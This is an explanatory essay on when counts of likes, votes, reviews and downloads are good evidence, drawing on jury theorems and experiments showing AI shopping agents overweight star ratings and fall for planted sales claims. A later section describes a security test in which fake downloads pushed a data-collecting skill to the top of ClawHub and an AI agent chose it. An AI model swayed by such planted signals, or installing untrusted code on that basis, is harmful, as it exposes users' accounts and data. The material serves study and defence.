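# When AI Systems Should Count Popularity Signals as Reasons for Action

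## What a count of likes, votes or reviews can show

A popularity signal is a visible count or summary of what many people, or many software agents, have expressed. Examples include the likes under a post, the stars on a product page, the download figure beside a piece of software, the signatures on a petition and a message reporting that most of a team voted for something. People have long used these signals as shortcuts, and AI systems now use them too. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, such as a web browser or a payment account, so it can do things like buy a kettle or install a program. An agent shopping for a kettle will see a star rating on nearly every page it opens. Developers also collect people's judgements of models' past answers and train models on the pooled results.

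### Four readings of one number

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 member households in a housing association take the same side on an issue. Their agreement can be a reason for different actions, depending on the issue.

If the 800 households report that a local plumber does reliable work, an outsider can treat the count as evidence of quality, meaning evidence that something is good, safe or true. If they say they would like the courtyard lit at night, the count is evidence of wants, meaning evidence of what people prefer or would endorse. It is strong evidence of that preference but shows almost nothing about whether lights reduce burglary, since the households may have no knowledge of the subject.

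If the association holds a ballot on the lights under its own rules and gets 800 votes in favour, the committee has a mandate, meaning authority to act because a group entitled to decide did so under agreed rules. Eight hundred ticks on a form that a lighting company left in the lobby would record the same wishes but give the committee no power to spend anybody's money. Finally, suppose 800 households exchange documents in one file format. A newcomer has a reason to adopt that format even if a better one exists, because the other households will be able to open the newcomer's files. This is a coordination reason, since matching the majority is useful in itself.

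Either reading can hold without the other. The format's popularity is poor evidence that its engineers did good work, and the ballot binds the committee even if the 200 who lost were right about burglary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly distinguishes an epistemic view of voting, concerned only with reaching decisions that are correct by an external standard, from a procedural view, concerned with participation rights and legitimacy. Jansen's *Ad populum arguments in a political context* examines politicians' appeals to "the will of the people" as a reason for a decision, which argumentation theorists often treat as fallacious on their face. Such an appeal is relevant if the claim is that voters want the policy or have authorised it. Using it to show that the policy will work requires a separate argument, and the best-known argument of that kind comes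 from the eighteenth century.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about groups that choose by majority between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, independently of the others, and that probability is above one half, then the chance that the majority is correct rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

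Dedrick (2019), in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?*, illustrates this with a jury of three, each right two times in three. All three are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two are right with probability 12/27, so the majority is right about 74% of the time, more often than any single member. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number. This happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

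If each person has a 40% chance of being right instead of 60%, the same arithmetic gives the majority about a 2% chance of being right. A larger crowd makes the majority more likely to go whichever way its members lean, whether that is right or wrong.

Condorcet's theorem explicitly assumes competence and independence. It also implicitly assumes that people vote for what they think is correct and that they are all answering the same question. Critics have a standard objection to each assumption.

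Voters may not be competent enough for a majority to be reliable. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrary sequence of independent voters will almost surely not satisfy the theorem's conclusion, that the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows, unless the count weights votes by how rational the voters are. This result depends heavily on the word "arbitrary", which means that nothing is known about the voters beforehand. Someone who has boiled water in a kettle for a month has evidence about whether it leaks, but may do no better than a coin flip at judging whether its plastic is safe. Competence therefore depends on both the person and the type of question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems points out that people who are right more often than not in general can be wrong more often than not on confusing cases.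 Adding voters can even lower a group's accuracy if they know much less than the existing voters.

The objection to assuming that people vote sincerely is more surprising, because it applies even to voters who all want the correct outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a juror on a nine-member jury who believes the defendant is guilty. She notices that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, so innocence is more likely than she had thought, and she votes to acquit. If everyone reasons like this, the jury acquits a defendant whom every member believes guilty. According to the entry, real voters probably don't reason this way, because in a large group the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference for voting honestly outweighs the strategic reason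 not to. Online ratings can be insincere for simpler reasons, as when people give five stars as a favour to a friend or one star to punish a courier.

Reviewers must also be answering the same question. If half are rating a kettle and half are rating its delivery, the average measures neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a presidential election, in which some voters may be judging who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. There must also be a correct answer, which is doubtful for matters of taste. Condorcet's own version covers only a choice between two options. Dedrick observes that "the Chrysler minivan is the best minivan" looks like a yes-or-no claim but depends on ranking every minivan on sale. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the result to more than two options. They showed that the most popular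 option in a very large group is almost certain to be the correct one, provided each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any particular rival. They still assumed that voters judge independently.

### Independence and the effective number

Independence means that people's errors are unrelated, so each like, vote or review adds new information. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains that this isn't enough for independence, because the same causes can still affect their votes, such as hearing the same witness, learning the same concepts or sitting in the same hot room. Voters who share evidence tend to be right together when it is good and wrong together when it is misleading.

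Statisticians have a simple way to price this. The average of *n* independent judgements, each with variance *v*, has variance *v/n*. If every pair of judgements has correlation *r*, the variance of the average becomes (*v/n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Setting this equal to the variance of *m* independent judgements and solving for *m* gives the effective number, the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the larger correlated set:

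effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r* and stops there. For a thousand opinions with an average correlation of 0.05, it is about 20. The ceiling arrives early, too:

| Opinions counted | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 3.3 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace the formula to a correction that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same kind of equivalence for expert estimates. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, because each additional one contributes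 so little. They add that experts agree much more in some fields than in others.

Correlation between voters can make a majority vote much less reliable. A thousand independent voters who are each right 60% of the time are practically certain to produce a correct majority. If the correlation between their votes is 0.05, the probability drops to a little over 80%. This figure has the right scale but is approximate. The formula matches only the spread of an average, and some patterns of dependence do not reduce to correlations between pairs.

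A correlation of 0.05 also requires little copying. In a classic model, each voter copies a single opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, restates this model in terms of covariance and correlation. In the simplest case, where leader and followers are equally competent, the correlation between two followers is the square of the copying probability. Voters who copy the leader 22% of the time therefore have a correlation of about 0.05.

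More reviews can stop improving a crowd's accuracy even when no reviewer copies another. Suppose that for eight products in ten, buyers' first-week impressions are a good guide, and each buyer judges the product correctly 70% of the time. The other two have a fault that stays hidden until the warranty runs out, and each buyer judges them correctly only 30% of the time. The majority of a very large crowd will be right about the first eight and wrong about the other two, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. The correlation between two buyers is about 0.11, so even a very large number of reviews is worth only about nine independent ones. The same pattern underlies a revised jury theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as preferable to Condorcet's. In that version, larger groups still do better, but they do not become infallible, because the evidence they share limits their accuracy.

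Copies of one language model are an extreme case. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to thirty copies of a small open model answer hard multiple-choice questions and then debate. The correlation between the copies' answers was about 0.97 before the debate, and afterwards thirty copies gave about 1.2 effective answers. On free-form mathematics problems, the copies' initial answers varied more. Thirty copies gave about six effective answers when each reconsidered only its own work, and about 1.8 when they read one another's. These figures measure how varied the answers were. When the researchers instead measured whether the copies were right or wrong together, the number of effective opinions had a fixed upper limit even without debate. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised that limit.

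A count does not show *r*. A rating of 4.7 from 12,000 buyers looks the same whether the buyers judged separately or all followed one video. Estimating *r* requires either a record of how the same people did on earlier questions with known answers, or knowledge of how the count came about.

### When a count carries no information

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the dependence on origins exact. For an item that may be good or bad:

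odds of good after seeing the count = odds of good before × (probability of such a count if good ÷ probability of such a count if bad)

Suppose half the phone chargers on a marketplace are safe, and that 60% of the safe ones and 15% of the unsafe ones have more than a thousand good reviews. A charger with that many good reviews then has an 80% chance of being safe. If the sellers of unsafe chargers buy reviews until 60% of theirs also pass a thousand, that chance falls to 50%, the same as before the buyer looked at the reviews. If honest sellers also get crowded out, so that only 30% of safe chargers pass a thousand, the chance falls to one in three, and a high count becomes mild evidence that a charger is unsafe. Review counts can be uninformative even without fraud. If they depend on advertising budgets, and good and bad products have equal budgets, they don't help a buyer tell the two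 apart.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) applies the same reasoning to a novice who is tempted to choose between rival experts by counting how many are on each side. When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the weight of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios. The first is how much more likely X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second is how much more likely Y is to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees either way, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as it is 40% whether X is right or wrong. For the same reason, a rumour gains no credibility when a fourth person repeats it. An information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and their own information no longer shows, can make a count uninformative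 in this way without anybody intending it.

Y's agreement with X adds evidence if Y reached the view by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or if Y started from X's reasons but tested them hard enough that Y would have caught a mistake. Goldman therefore allows that agreement among scientists who criticize each other's work can count for a lot, and that a small group can outweigh a larger one. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

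When the origin of a count is unknown, independence seems a poor default assumption about the opinions behind it. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that one may treat each opinion as independent without evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejected that default because people who work in one field very commonly share some third influence. His answer looks even stronger for online ratings, where the next person to rate can usually see the running total.

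Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but rejects the general principle that opinions which are not independent add nothing. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. For example, if people choose carefully whom to follow, and drop leaders who turn out to be wrong, then a large following is some evidence about the leader, even though no follower has examined the claim itself. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because such followers are more likely to back a leader who is right. Evidence of copying therefore does not by itself make a count worthless.

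### The appeal to popularity as a fallacy

Logic textbooks list "many people believe it, so it is true" as a standard fallacy, called *ad populum*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of telling someone that everyone else has a car and can drive, so he should too. *Fallacies* argues that wide belief or practice is not compelling evidence that a thing is true or ought to be done, and that the general public is an authority on few subjects.

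Calling an appeal to popularity a fallacy is fair when the number is supposed to settle the matter alone, but too sweeping as a ban on all such appeals. Dedrick argues that some bare appeals to popularity are legitimate inferences, and proposes using Condorcet's conditions to identify them and to explain why others fail. The claim must be a clear choice between two options, and the believers must be competent to judge it and must have judged independently.

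Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, offers a test that works where Condorcet's set-up does not apply, which is whether the best explanation of people's agreement includes the truth of what they agree on. Two of the cases pass. A man who thinks the recycling goes out tomorrow sees his whole street's bins on the kerb this morning, and sensibly changes his mind. If ten people work a hard sum separately and all get 138, an onlooker who has never seen the problem should believe the answer is 138. But if nine of the ten copied from the tenth, directly or through others, the copying explains the agreement, and the onlooker should trust 138 exactly as much as she trusts the one person who did the sum. Agreement can fail the test even when everyone's belief is reasonable. In another of Kelly's cases, a man has framed the butler so skilfully that everyone reasonably believes the butler is guilty.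 The framer learns nothing from their agreement, because he knows where the evidence came from.

John Stuart Mill thought that for a capable thinker, other people's opinions were only second-hand evidence, a prompt to look at their reasons. Kelly replies that they are worth more than that, because even someone who has all the evidence can misread it, and can check their reading against other people's. So a system that can inspect a product's specifications or a program's code still has some use for what other people concluded, provided those people also examined the evidence.

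### What to ask of a count

The theory leaves five questions to put to any popularity signal.

1. Whom does the count cover? Reviews come from the buyers who bothered to write one, and a petition has no column for the people who declined to sign.
2. What did they answer? A click may record curiosity or annoyance, which is some distance from wanting more of the same.
3. How independent were they? It matters whether they saw the running total first, whether they relied on one source, and, if they are AI agents, whether they run on the same model.
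4. Who could fake the count, and at what cost? The Bayesian ratio depends on how easily a bad item can acquire the same number as a good one.
5. What is the count a reason for? The 800 ticks on the lighting company's form may be honest and independent, and they still do not authorise the committee to buy a single lamp.

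## How shopping agents use star ratings and review counts

Someone who asks an AI agent to buy toothpaste usually lets the agent choose the product. The agent sees a page of listings, each with a price, an average star rating and a number of reviews, and has to weigh these against one another. Researchers can measure how it weighs them by changing the numbers at random and recording what the agent buys.

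### The ACES experiments

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies shopping agents in a mock online shop, the Agentic e-CommercE Simulator (ACES). Each page shows eight products in two rows of four. The products come from Amazon's listings in eight categories, from toilet paper to washing machines. The agent gets an image of the page and a general request to buy an item of that kind, with no indication of the shopper's tastes. It cannot read the reviews, so the average rating and the number of reviews are its only information from earlier buyers.

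Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached badges to random products. A "Sponsored" badge marks an advertisement, "Overall Pick" marks the shop's own recommendation, and a scarcity badge means stock is running out. In a real shop, good products tend to have high ratings, top positions and badges together, so it is hard to know what swayed a buyer. In ACES, the changes to a stapler's rating are unrelated to its quality, so any resulting change in its sales comes from the displayed rating.

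The main analysis covers three models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each made between about 3,750 and 3,950 purchases. The researchers fitted a conditional logit model to these, a standard tool in economics for choices among a fixed set of options. It gives each listing a utility, a score for how attractive the listing is to the agent:

utility = *a* × stars + *b* × ln(reviews) + *c* × ln(price) + badge effects + position effects + product effect + noise

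The product effect covers whatever stays the same between trials, such as the brand and the picture. The noise is a fresh random draw for each listing, and the agent buys the listing with the highest total. If *V* stands for the utility without the noise, and the noise follows the distribution that the logit model assumes, the chance of buying product *i* is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*V*ᵢ) / (exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂) + … + exp(*V*₈))

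If one product's *V* rises by *d* and nothing else on the page changes, its odds against the other seven combined grow by a factor of exp(*d*). Because *V* uses the logarithm of the review count, a rise from 50 to 100 reviews has the same effect as a rise from 5,000 to 10,000.

If Claude Sonnet 4 buys a product 10% of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raises that share to 15.4%, while doubling the number of reviews instead raises it to 12.9%. The model's coefficient on stars is 4.913, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.491 to the product's utility. This multiplies its odds of being bought by exp(0.491), or about 1.63, from 0.111 to 0.182. Doubling the reviews adds 0.415 × ln(2), or 0.288, to the utility. The table gives the same calculation for all three models.

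| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on stars | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Coefficient on ln(reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| Coefficient on "Overall Pick" | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| A 10% share, after 0.1 extra stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| A 10% share, after doubling the reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| A 10% share, after adding "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

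If a product's rating rose by 0.1 stars, its seller could raise the price by about a quarter without making Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to buy it. The equivalent increase is about a third for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 would therefore be about as likely to buy a lamp for $50 as the same lamp for $30 with a rating 0.1 stars lower.

The "Overall Pick" badge has an even larger effect on two of the three models. It raises a 10% share to more than 40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it offsets a 92% price increase with Claude Sonnet 4. Giving the badge some weight is reasonable, since a shop may know things the page leaves out, such as how often buyers return the product. But if the shop awards the badge partly for high ratings, an agent that favours both the badge and high ratings counts the same reviews twice. A "Sponsored" badge lowers a 10% share to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

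A random position on the page carries no information about a product, yet moving a product from the bottom row to the top affects Claude Sonnet 4's choices as much as adding a quarter of a star to its rating. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this, and the bias persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. The weights in the table therefore describe how these agents respond to a page, not how much weight the numbers should get.

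A later poster for the project, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Like the earlier models, these were more likely to buy products that were cheaper, better rated, more reviewed or endorsed by the shop, and less likely to buy sponsored ones. The effect of a product's position still differed from model to model.

### ABxLab and a human comparison

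In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts each web page and edits it before the agent sees it. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and could scroll and click through them before putting one product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products. The products in each pair came from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and ratings no more than ten points apart on a 100-point scale.

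For 14 of the 17 models, having the higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by between 34 and 81 percentage points. The increase was 43 points for GPT-4.1, 47 for Claude Sonnet 4, 62 for GPT-5 and 81 for OpenAI's o4-mini, the largest of any model. Two of the three remaining models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, showed hardly any effect because their choices depended heavily on which page they had opened first, which is a poor basis for choosing a product.

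The researchers also gave the same pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. A higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 5 points, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. This result shows how unusual the agents are, but it is a poor standard for judging how well they shop. The participants weren't paying for the products, and someone clicking through 50 pairs may not bother to compare ratings. An agent that reads every number on a page could reasonably use ratings more than they did.

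A comparison with field data also suggests that shopping agents respond to star ratings much more strongly than people do. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, published by Evan Magnusson in 2022, in which an extra half star was estimated to raise a product's sales by about 5%. That would lift a 10% share to 10.5%. If the ACES equation holds for a rating gap that large, half a star would lift the same share to 56% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% with GPT-4.1. The comparison is loose because browsing on Wayfair differs from choosing among eight listings in a mock shop.

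The agents also seemed to follow rules more than they weighed the size of differences. When two products had different ratings, Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was 30 percentage points more likely to buy the cheaper one. When the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, that preference rose to 93 points. Several other models showed the same pattern, as if they compared ratings first and used price only to break a tie. When the researchers varied the size of the gaps, larger gaps affected choices only slightly more than modest ones did. Larger gaps should matter more, because a half-star difference between two kettles is much stronger evidence than a tenth-star difference, unless both kettles have only a handful of reviews.

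In some trials, ABxLab also added a slogan under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that more than 50,000 customers had bought it. Other slogans cited an expert recommendation or offered free shipping. On average, the ten slogans raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 13 percentage points when ratings and prices differed, and by 53 points when both were equal. The figures for OpenAI's o3 were 8 and 48. These models apparently used the slogan mostly as a tie-breaker, which is defensible if the slogan is true. Claude Sonnet 4's behavior is harder to defend, because a slogan moved its choices by 37 points even when ratings and prices differed. The best-seller slogan gives no sales figure or time period, yet it was the third most effective of the ten, behind a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter and a two-for-one offer.

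### How much weight a rating deserves

A rating from a few reviews is a noisy estimate of what a larger group of buyers would say. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each product's average toward the average for similar products, and pulls harder when there are fewer reviews:

adjusted rating = (*k* × prior mean + *n* × product's average) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of reviews, the prior mean is the typical rating in the category, and *k* is the number of reviews the prior mean counts as. Suppose the typical rating is 4.2 and *k* is 50. A product with 4.8 stars from 12 reviews then has an adjusted rating of (50 × 4.2 + 12 × 4.8) / 62, or 4.32. A product with 4.6 stars from 2,000 reviews has an adjusted rating of 4.59, so it now ranks above the first.

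An agent can estimate *k* from data by dividing the variance of individual ratings for one product by the variance between products' true averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars and the true averages in the category have a standard deviation of 0.17, *k* is about 50. In a category where products differ more, *k* is smaller, and an agent should trust a product's average rating after fewer reviews.

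With those figures, and if the errors are roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 96% chance that buyers in general would rate the product with 2,000 reviews higher. But this assumes the reviewers' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between reviewers of the same product, the formula for the effective number reduces the 2,000 reviews to about 20 and the 12 reviews to about 8. The adjusted ratings become 4.31 and 4.28, and the chance falls to about 56%.

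The fitted equation predicts that all three ACES agents would correctly favor the product with 2,000 reviews, at odds of about 3 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4, 4 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 to 1 for GPT-4.1. For each model, an extra 0.1 stars improves a product's odds about as much as tripling its number of reviews.

This exchange rate stays the same however many reviews a product already has, even though extra reviews matter less as the count grows. Tripling the reviews of the 4.8-star product from 12 to 36 raises its adjusted rating by 0.13, so an agent that treats this as worth 0.1 stars is close. Tripling the reviews of the 4.6-star product from 2,000 to 6,000 raises its adjusted rating by less than 0.01. Going from 2,000 to 200,000 reviews also makes the average hardly more informative, yet by the same equation it would multiply a product's odds by about 7 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 30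 with GPT-4.1.

More reviews should count against a product with a below-average rating. A 3.8-star product has an adjusted rating of 4.12 with 12 reviews but 3.81 with 2,000, because a low average across that many reviews is unlikely to be bad luck. The ACES equation uses the same review-count coefficient for good and bad ratings, so it cannot show whether the agents count more reviews against low-rated products.

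A large review count can still be a modest point in a product's favour for reasons other than precision. It suggests many people chose the product over its rivals, and for a phone or a printer it may mean spare parts and advice are easy to find. But it also reflects how long the product has been on sale and how prominently shops displayed it.

### Choosing between otherwise identical products

ACES includes a simpler test, in which all eight listings are identical except that one has a rating 0.1 stars higher. The researchers treat choosing any other listing as a failure of rationality. A random choice would fail 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o failed 71.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 failed 15.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time, more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which failed 6.7% of the time. On a similar test where one listing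 was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 0.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect a small numerical difference.

When two products have the same number of reviews and are otherwise equal, a shopping agent should choose the one with the higher rating unless it has a specific reason not to, such as a rating so high that it suggests paid reviews. Shrinkage pulls both ratings toward the same mean in the same proportion, so it doesn't change their order. The difference may well be noise, but the agent gives up nothing by choosing the higher-rated listing, so even very weak evidence is enough to decide.

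The premise doesn't specify how much an agent should give up for a better rating. Part of the answer comes from shrinkage. A difference of 0.1 stars between two products shrinks to about 0.02 if each has 12 reviews and to 0.07 if each has 100, but it stays near 0.1 if each has 2,000. With only 12 reviews each, a careful agent would pay almost nothing extra for the higher rating.

Even a precise star average may be a poor measure of quality. Cherep and colleagues cite *Navigating by the Stars* (2016), in which Bart De Langhe and colleagues found that customers' ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of product quality. Suppose the correlation in some category is 0.2, and true star averages vary between products as much as in the earlier example. If one product leads by 0.1 stars, and thousands of independent reviews have established that lead exactly, it has about a 53%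 chance of also doing better in laboratory tests. That is enough reason to choose it over an otherwise equal product, but a weak reason to pay 67% more.

In the tie-breaking test, where one of eight otherwise identical listings was rated a tenth of a star higher, GPT-4.1 chose the better-rated listing 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 71% of the time. The ACES equation from the main experiment predicts only about 25% and 19%. The effect of a tenth of a star therefore depends strongly on what else is on the page, which fits the tie-breaking habit that Cherep and colleagues found. Because the ACES coefficients are averages over the pages in the main experiment, they would mislead a seller or regulator who assumed that a given rating increase always has the same effect.

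### When popularity competes with the request

In most of these experiments, the agent has to guess what the shopper wants. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent requests that have a correct answer. Each shopping request lists requirements such as a brand, a material and a colour. One option meets them all, and each of the others misses exactly one. The researchers added an invented claim to one of the inferior options that it had sold more than 10,000 units in the last month. They call the resulting errors bandwagon bias.

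The test used 200 requests, run three times for each model, and compared how often the model chose the correct option with and without the claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.5% to 62.5%, GPT-4o from 86.0% to 66.5%, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from 89.5% to 71.0%. Gemini 3 Pro fell 28.5 points, from 84.0% to 55.5%, although the paper's summary puts the largest drop at 24.5. Falsely attributing the inferior option to a famous brand lowered accuracy less, by 5.5 to 10 points.

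These are clearer mistakes than any in ACES or ABxLab. The agent had no way to know that the sales claim was false, but its choice would have been wrong even if the claim had been true. The shopper had already told the agent that she wanted a ceramic kettle, and ten thousand purchases of a steel one would be evidence of what other buyers wanted.

In a similar test, models had to pick the best of several academic papers, as measured by reviewers' scores. The researchers added a false claim to a weaker paper that its code had 12,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and mark projects they like. Accuracy fell by 8 to 25.5 points. This error is more forgivable because wide use of a paper's code would be some evidence that its method works, and because the models had no explicit list of requirements to check.

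Better reasoning did not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The reasoning version scored 87.5% on clean shopping requests, against 82.5% for the original, but both scored 66.5% when the sales claim was present. A written warning to guard against bias and put quality first helped more, cutting GPT-4o's drop in score on the shopping test from 19.5 points to 8.5. A larger quality gap also helped, at least in hiring. When inferior candidates missed two of three criteria instead of one, GPT-4o chose correctly about 98% of the time or more under every bias the researchers tried.

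Each test choice involved only about five options, and the researchers made the inferior ones nearly good enough, so choices on real shopping pages may be easier. But products that almost meet a request are also common in real shops, and shoppers most need the agent to follow the request when it encounters them.

### The average buyer and this shopper

A star average summarises the ratings of people who bought and reviewed a product, and the shopper may differ from most of them. Suppose a pair of earphones averages 4.6 stars. Nine in ten reviewers find them comfortable and give them 4.9 on average, while the rest have small ears and give them 2. A rival pair averages 4.3 stars among buyers of every ear size. By the ACES equation, GPT-4.1 would favour the 4.6-star pair by about 12 to 1 if everything else were equal. That pair would suit most shoppers but would be the wrong choice for someone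 with small ears, however many reviews it has.

More reviews make the estimate of the average buyer's opinion more precise, but they can't correct the error that arises when the shopper differs from the average buyer. An agent can reduce that error only by learning something about the shopper and looking for reviews by similar people.

Agents respond to what they learn about a shopper, sometimes too strongly. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user valued highly rated products, or was on a tight budget, the agents chose mostly on that basis. Shoppers rarely mean their preferences so absolutely. A person on a tight budget may still want to avoid the cheapest kettle if two hundred people report that it leaks.

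A sounder procedure first removes the products that don't meet the shopper's requirements, which would have avoided the errors in the bandwagon test. The agent can then compare the adjusted ratings of the remaining products, pay extra for a higher rating only if the shopper would, and ask a question when the answer could change the choice. It should also give extra weight to reviews from people in the shopper's position, even if there are few of them. If only eleven reviews of the 4.6-star earphones mention small ears, and they average 2 stars, the agent can shrink that average toward the product's overall rating. With *k* still at 50, the result is (50 × 4.6 + 11 × 2) / 61, or 4.13. That is below the rival's 4.3, so eleven relevant reviews are enough to change the purchase.

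## Fake downloads, fake reviews and planted recommendations

Most of the shopping experiments used ratings and sales claims only in a mock shop. In early 2026, however, researchers at a security company faked a popularity signal in a working marketplace, and both people and an AI agent chose the product it promoted.

### The ClawHub download counter

OpenClaw is an AI agent that handles tasks such as email and scheduling. Its users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, the public marketplace for them. Each listing showed a download count, and skills with more downloads appeared higher in search results.

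Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test in which the company's researchers published a skill that looked like an ordinary tool for managing Outlook email and meetings. When it ran, it also sent them the user's account name and domain name. They deliberately kept this hidden part harmless, but a criminal could have used the same method to collect access keys or private files.

ClawHub limited how many downloads one user could add to the count. The researchers got around the limit and requested more than 20,000 false downloads, which took their skill to the top of its category within minutes. In six days the skill ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub's developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

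The figure of 3,900 counts runs, so there may have been far fewer users. There was also no comparison skill with a genuine download count, so nobody knows how many people would have installed this one without the fake downloads. Probably few would have, since a new skill with no downloads would have ranked at the bottom of the search results. Genuine downloads would then have raised the inflated count further.

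The researchers then asked their own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. It searched ClawHub, picked theirs and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score from both how well a skill's text matched the request and its number of downloads. This was a single demonstration by a company that offers a security add-on for OpenClaw, but the agent's explanation fits how the score worked.

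Even a genuine download count would have been weak evidence that the skill was safe. People who download an email tool can judge whether it sorts their email, but few of them read its code. The agent could reasonably have used downloads to make a shortlist. Before installing anything with access to a mailbox, it should have checked who published the skill, read the code and asked its owner. Inspection can also fail, since nobody had identified this skill as malicious when it went on ClawHub, but it at least examines the code that could do the damage.

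### Bought stars on GitHub

ClawHub's developers closed their loophole in a day, but the trade in fake GitHub stars has gone on for years. Merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100, and some users swap stars with one another. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for two suspicious patterns in public records of activity on the site from July 2019 to December 2024. One is an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other is a cluster of at least 50 accounts and ten projects, in which every project got stars from at least half the accounts within 30 days.

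The search turned up about six million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts sometimes star well-known projects as camouflage, so the researchers set aside projects where fakes made up only a small share of the stars. That left 18,617 projects that had probably run a fake-star campaign. Their share peaked in July 2024, when they made up 16.66% of all projects that gained 50 or more stars that month.

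An outsider cannot prove that a particular star is fake, and even a method that was right 99% of the time would have wrongly flagged about 180 projects. But 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Many of the missing projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise. One project they found while it was still online had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency.

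Fake stars did little to attract real ones. When a project's fake stars rose by 1% in a month, its new real stars rose by about 0.07% the next month and 0.03% the month after. A 1% rise in real stars was followed by rises of 0.36% and 0.15%. In later months, projects with more fake stars gained slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars might also neglect their projects. Still, they suggest that buying stars is a poor way for a start-up to gain lasting users. A thief, by contrast, needs only a few victims before GitHub notices, and 84% of the suspect projects were active for less than ten days.

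Some other signals were more reliable. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page, although those records cover just five programming languages. Some suspect projects also had packages in the public libraries from which programmers install code, and about 70% of these packages had no other open-source package relying on them. An agent choosing software can look up which projects rely on it, which is more informative than a star because another developer has to build something with the code.

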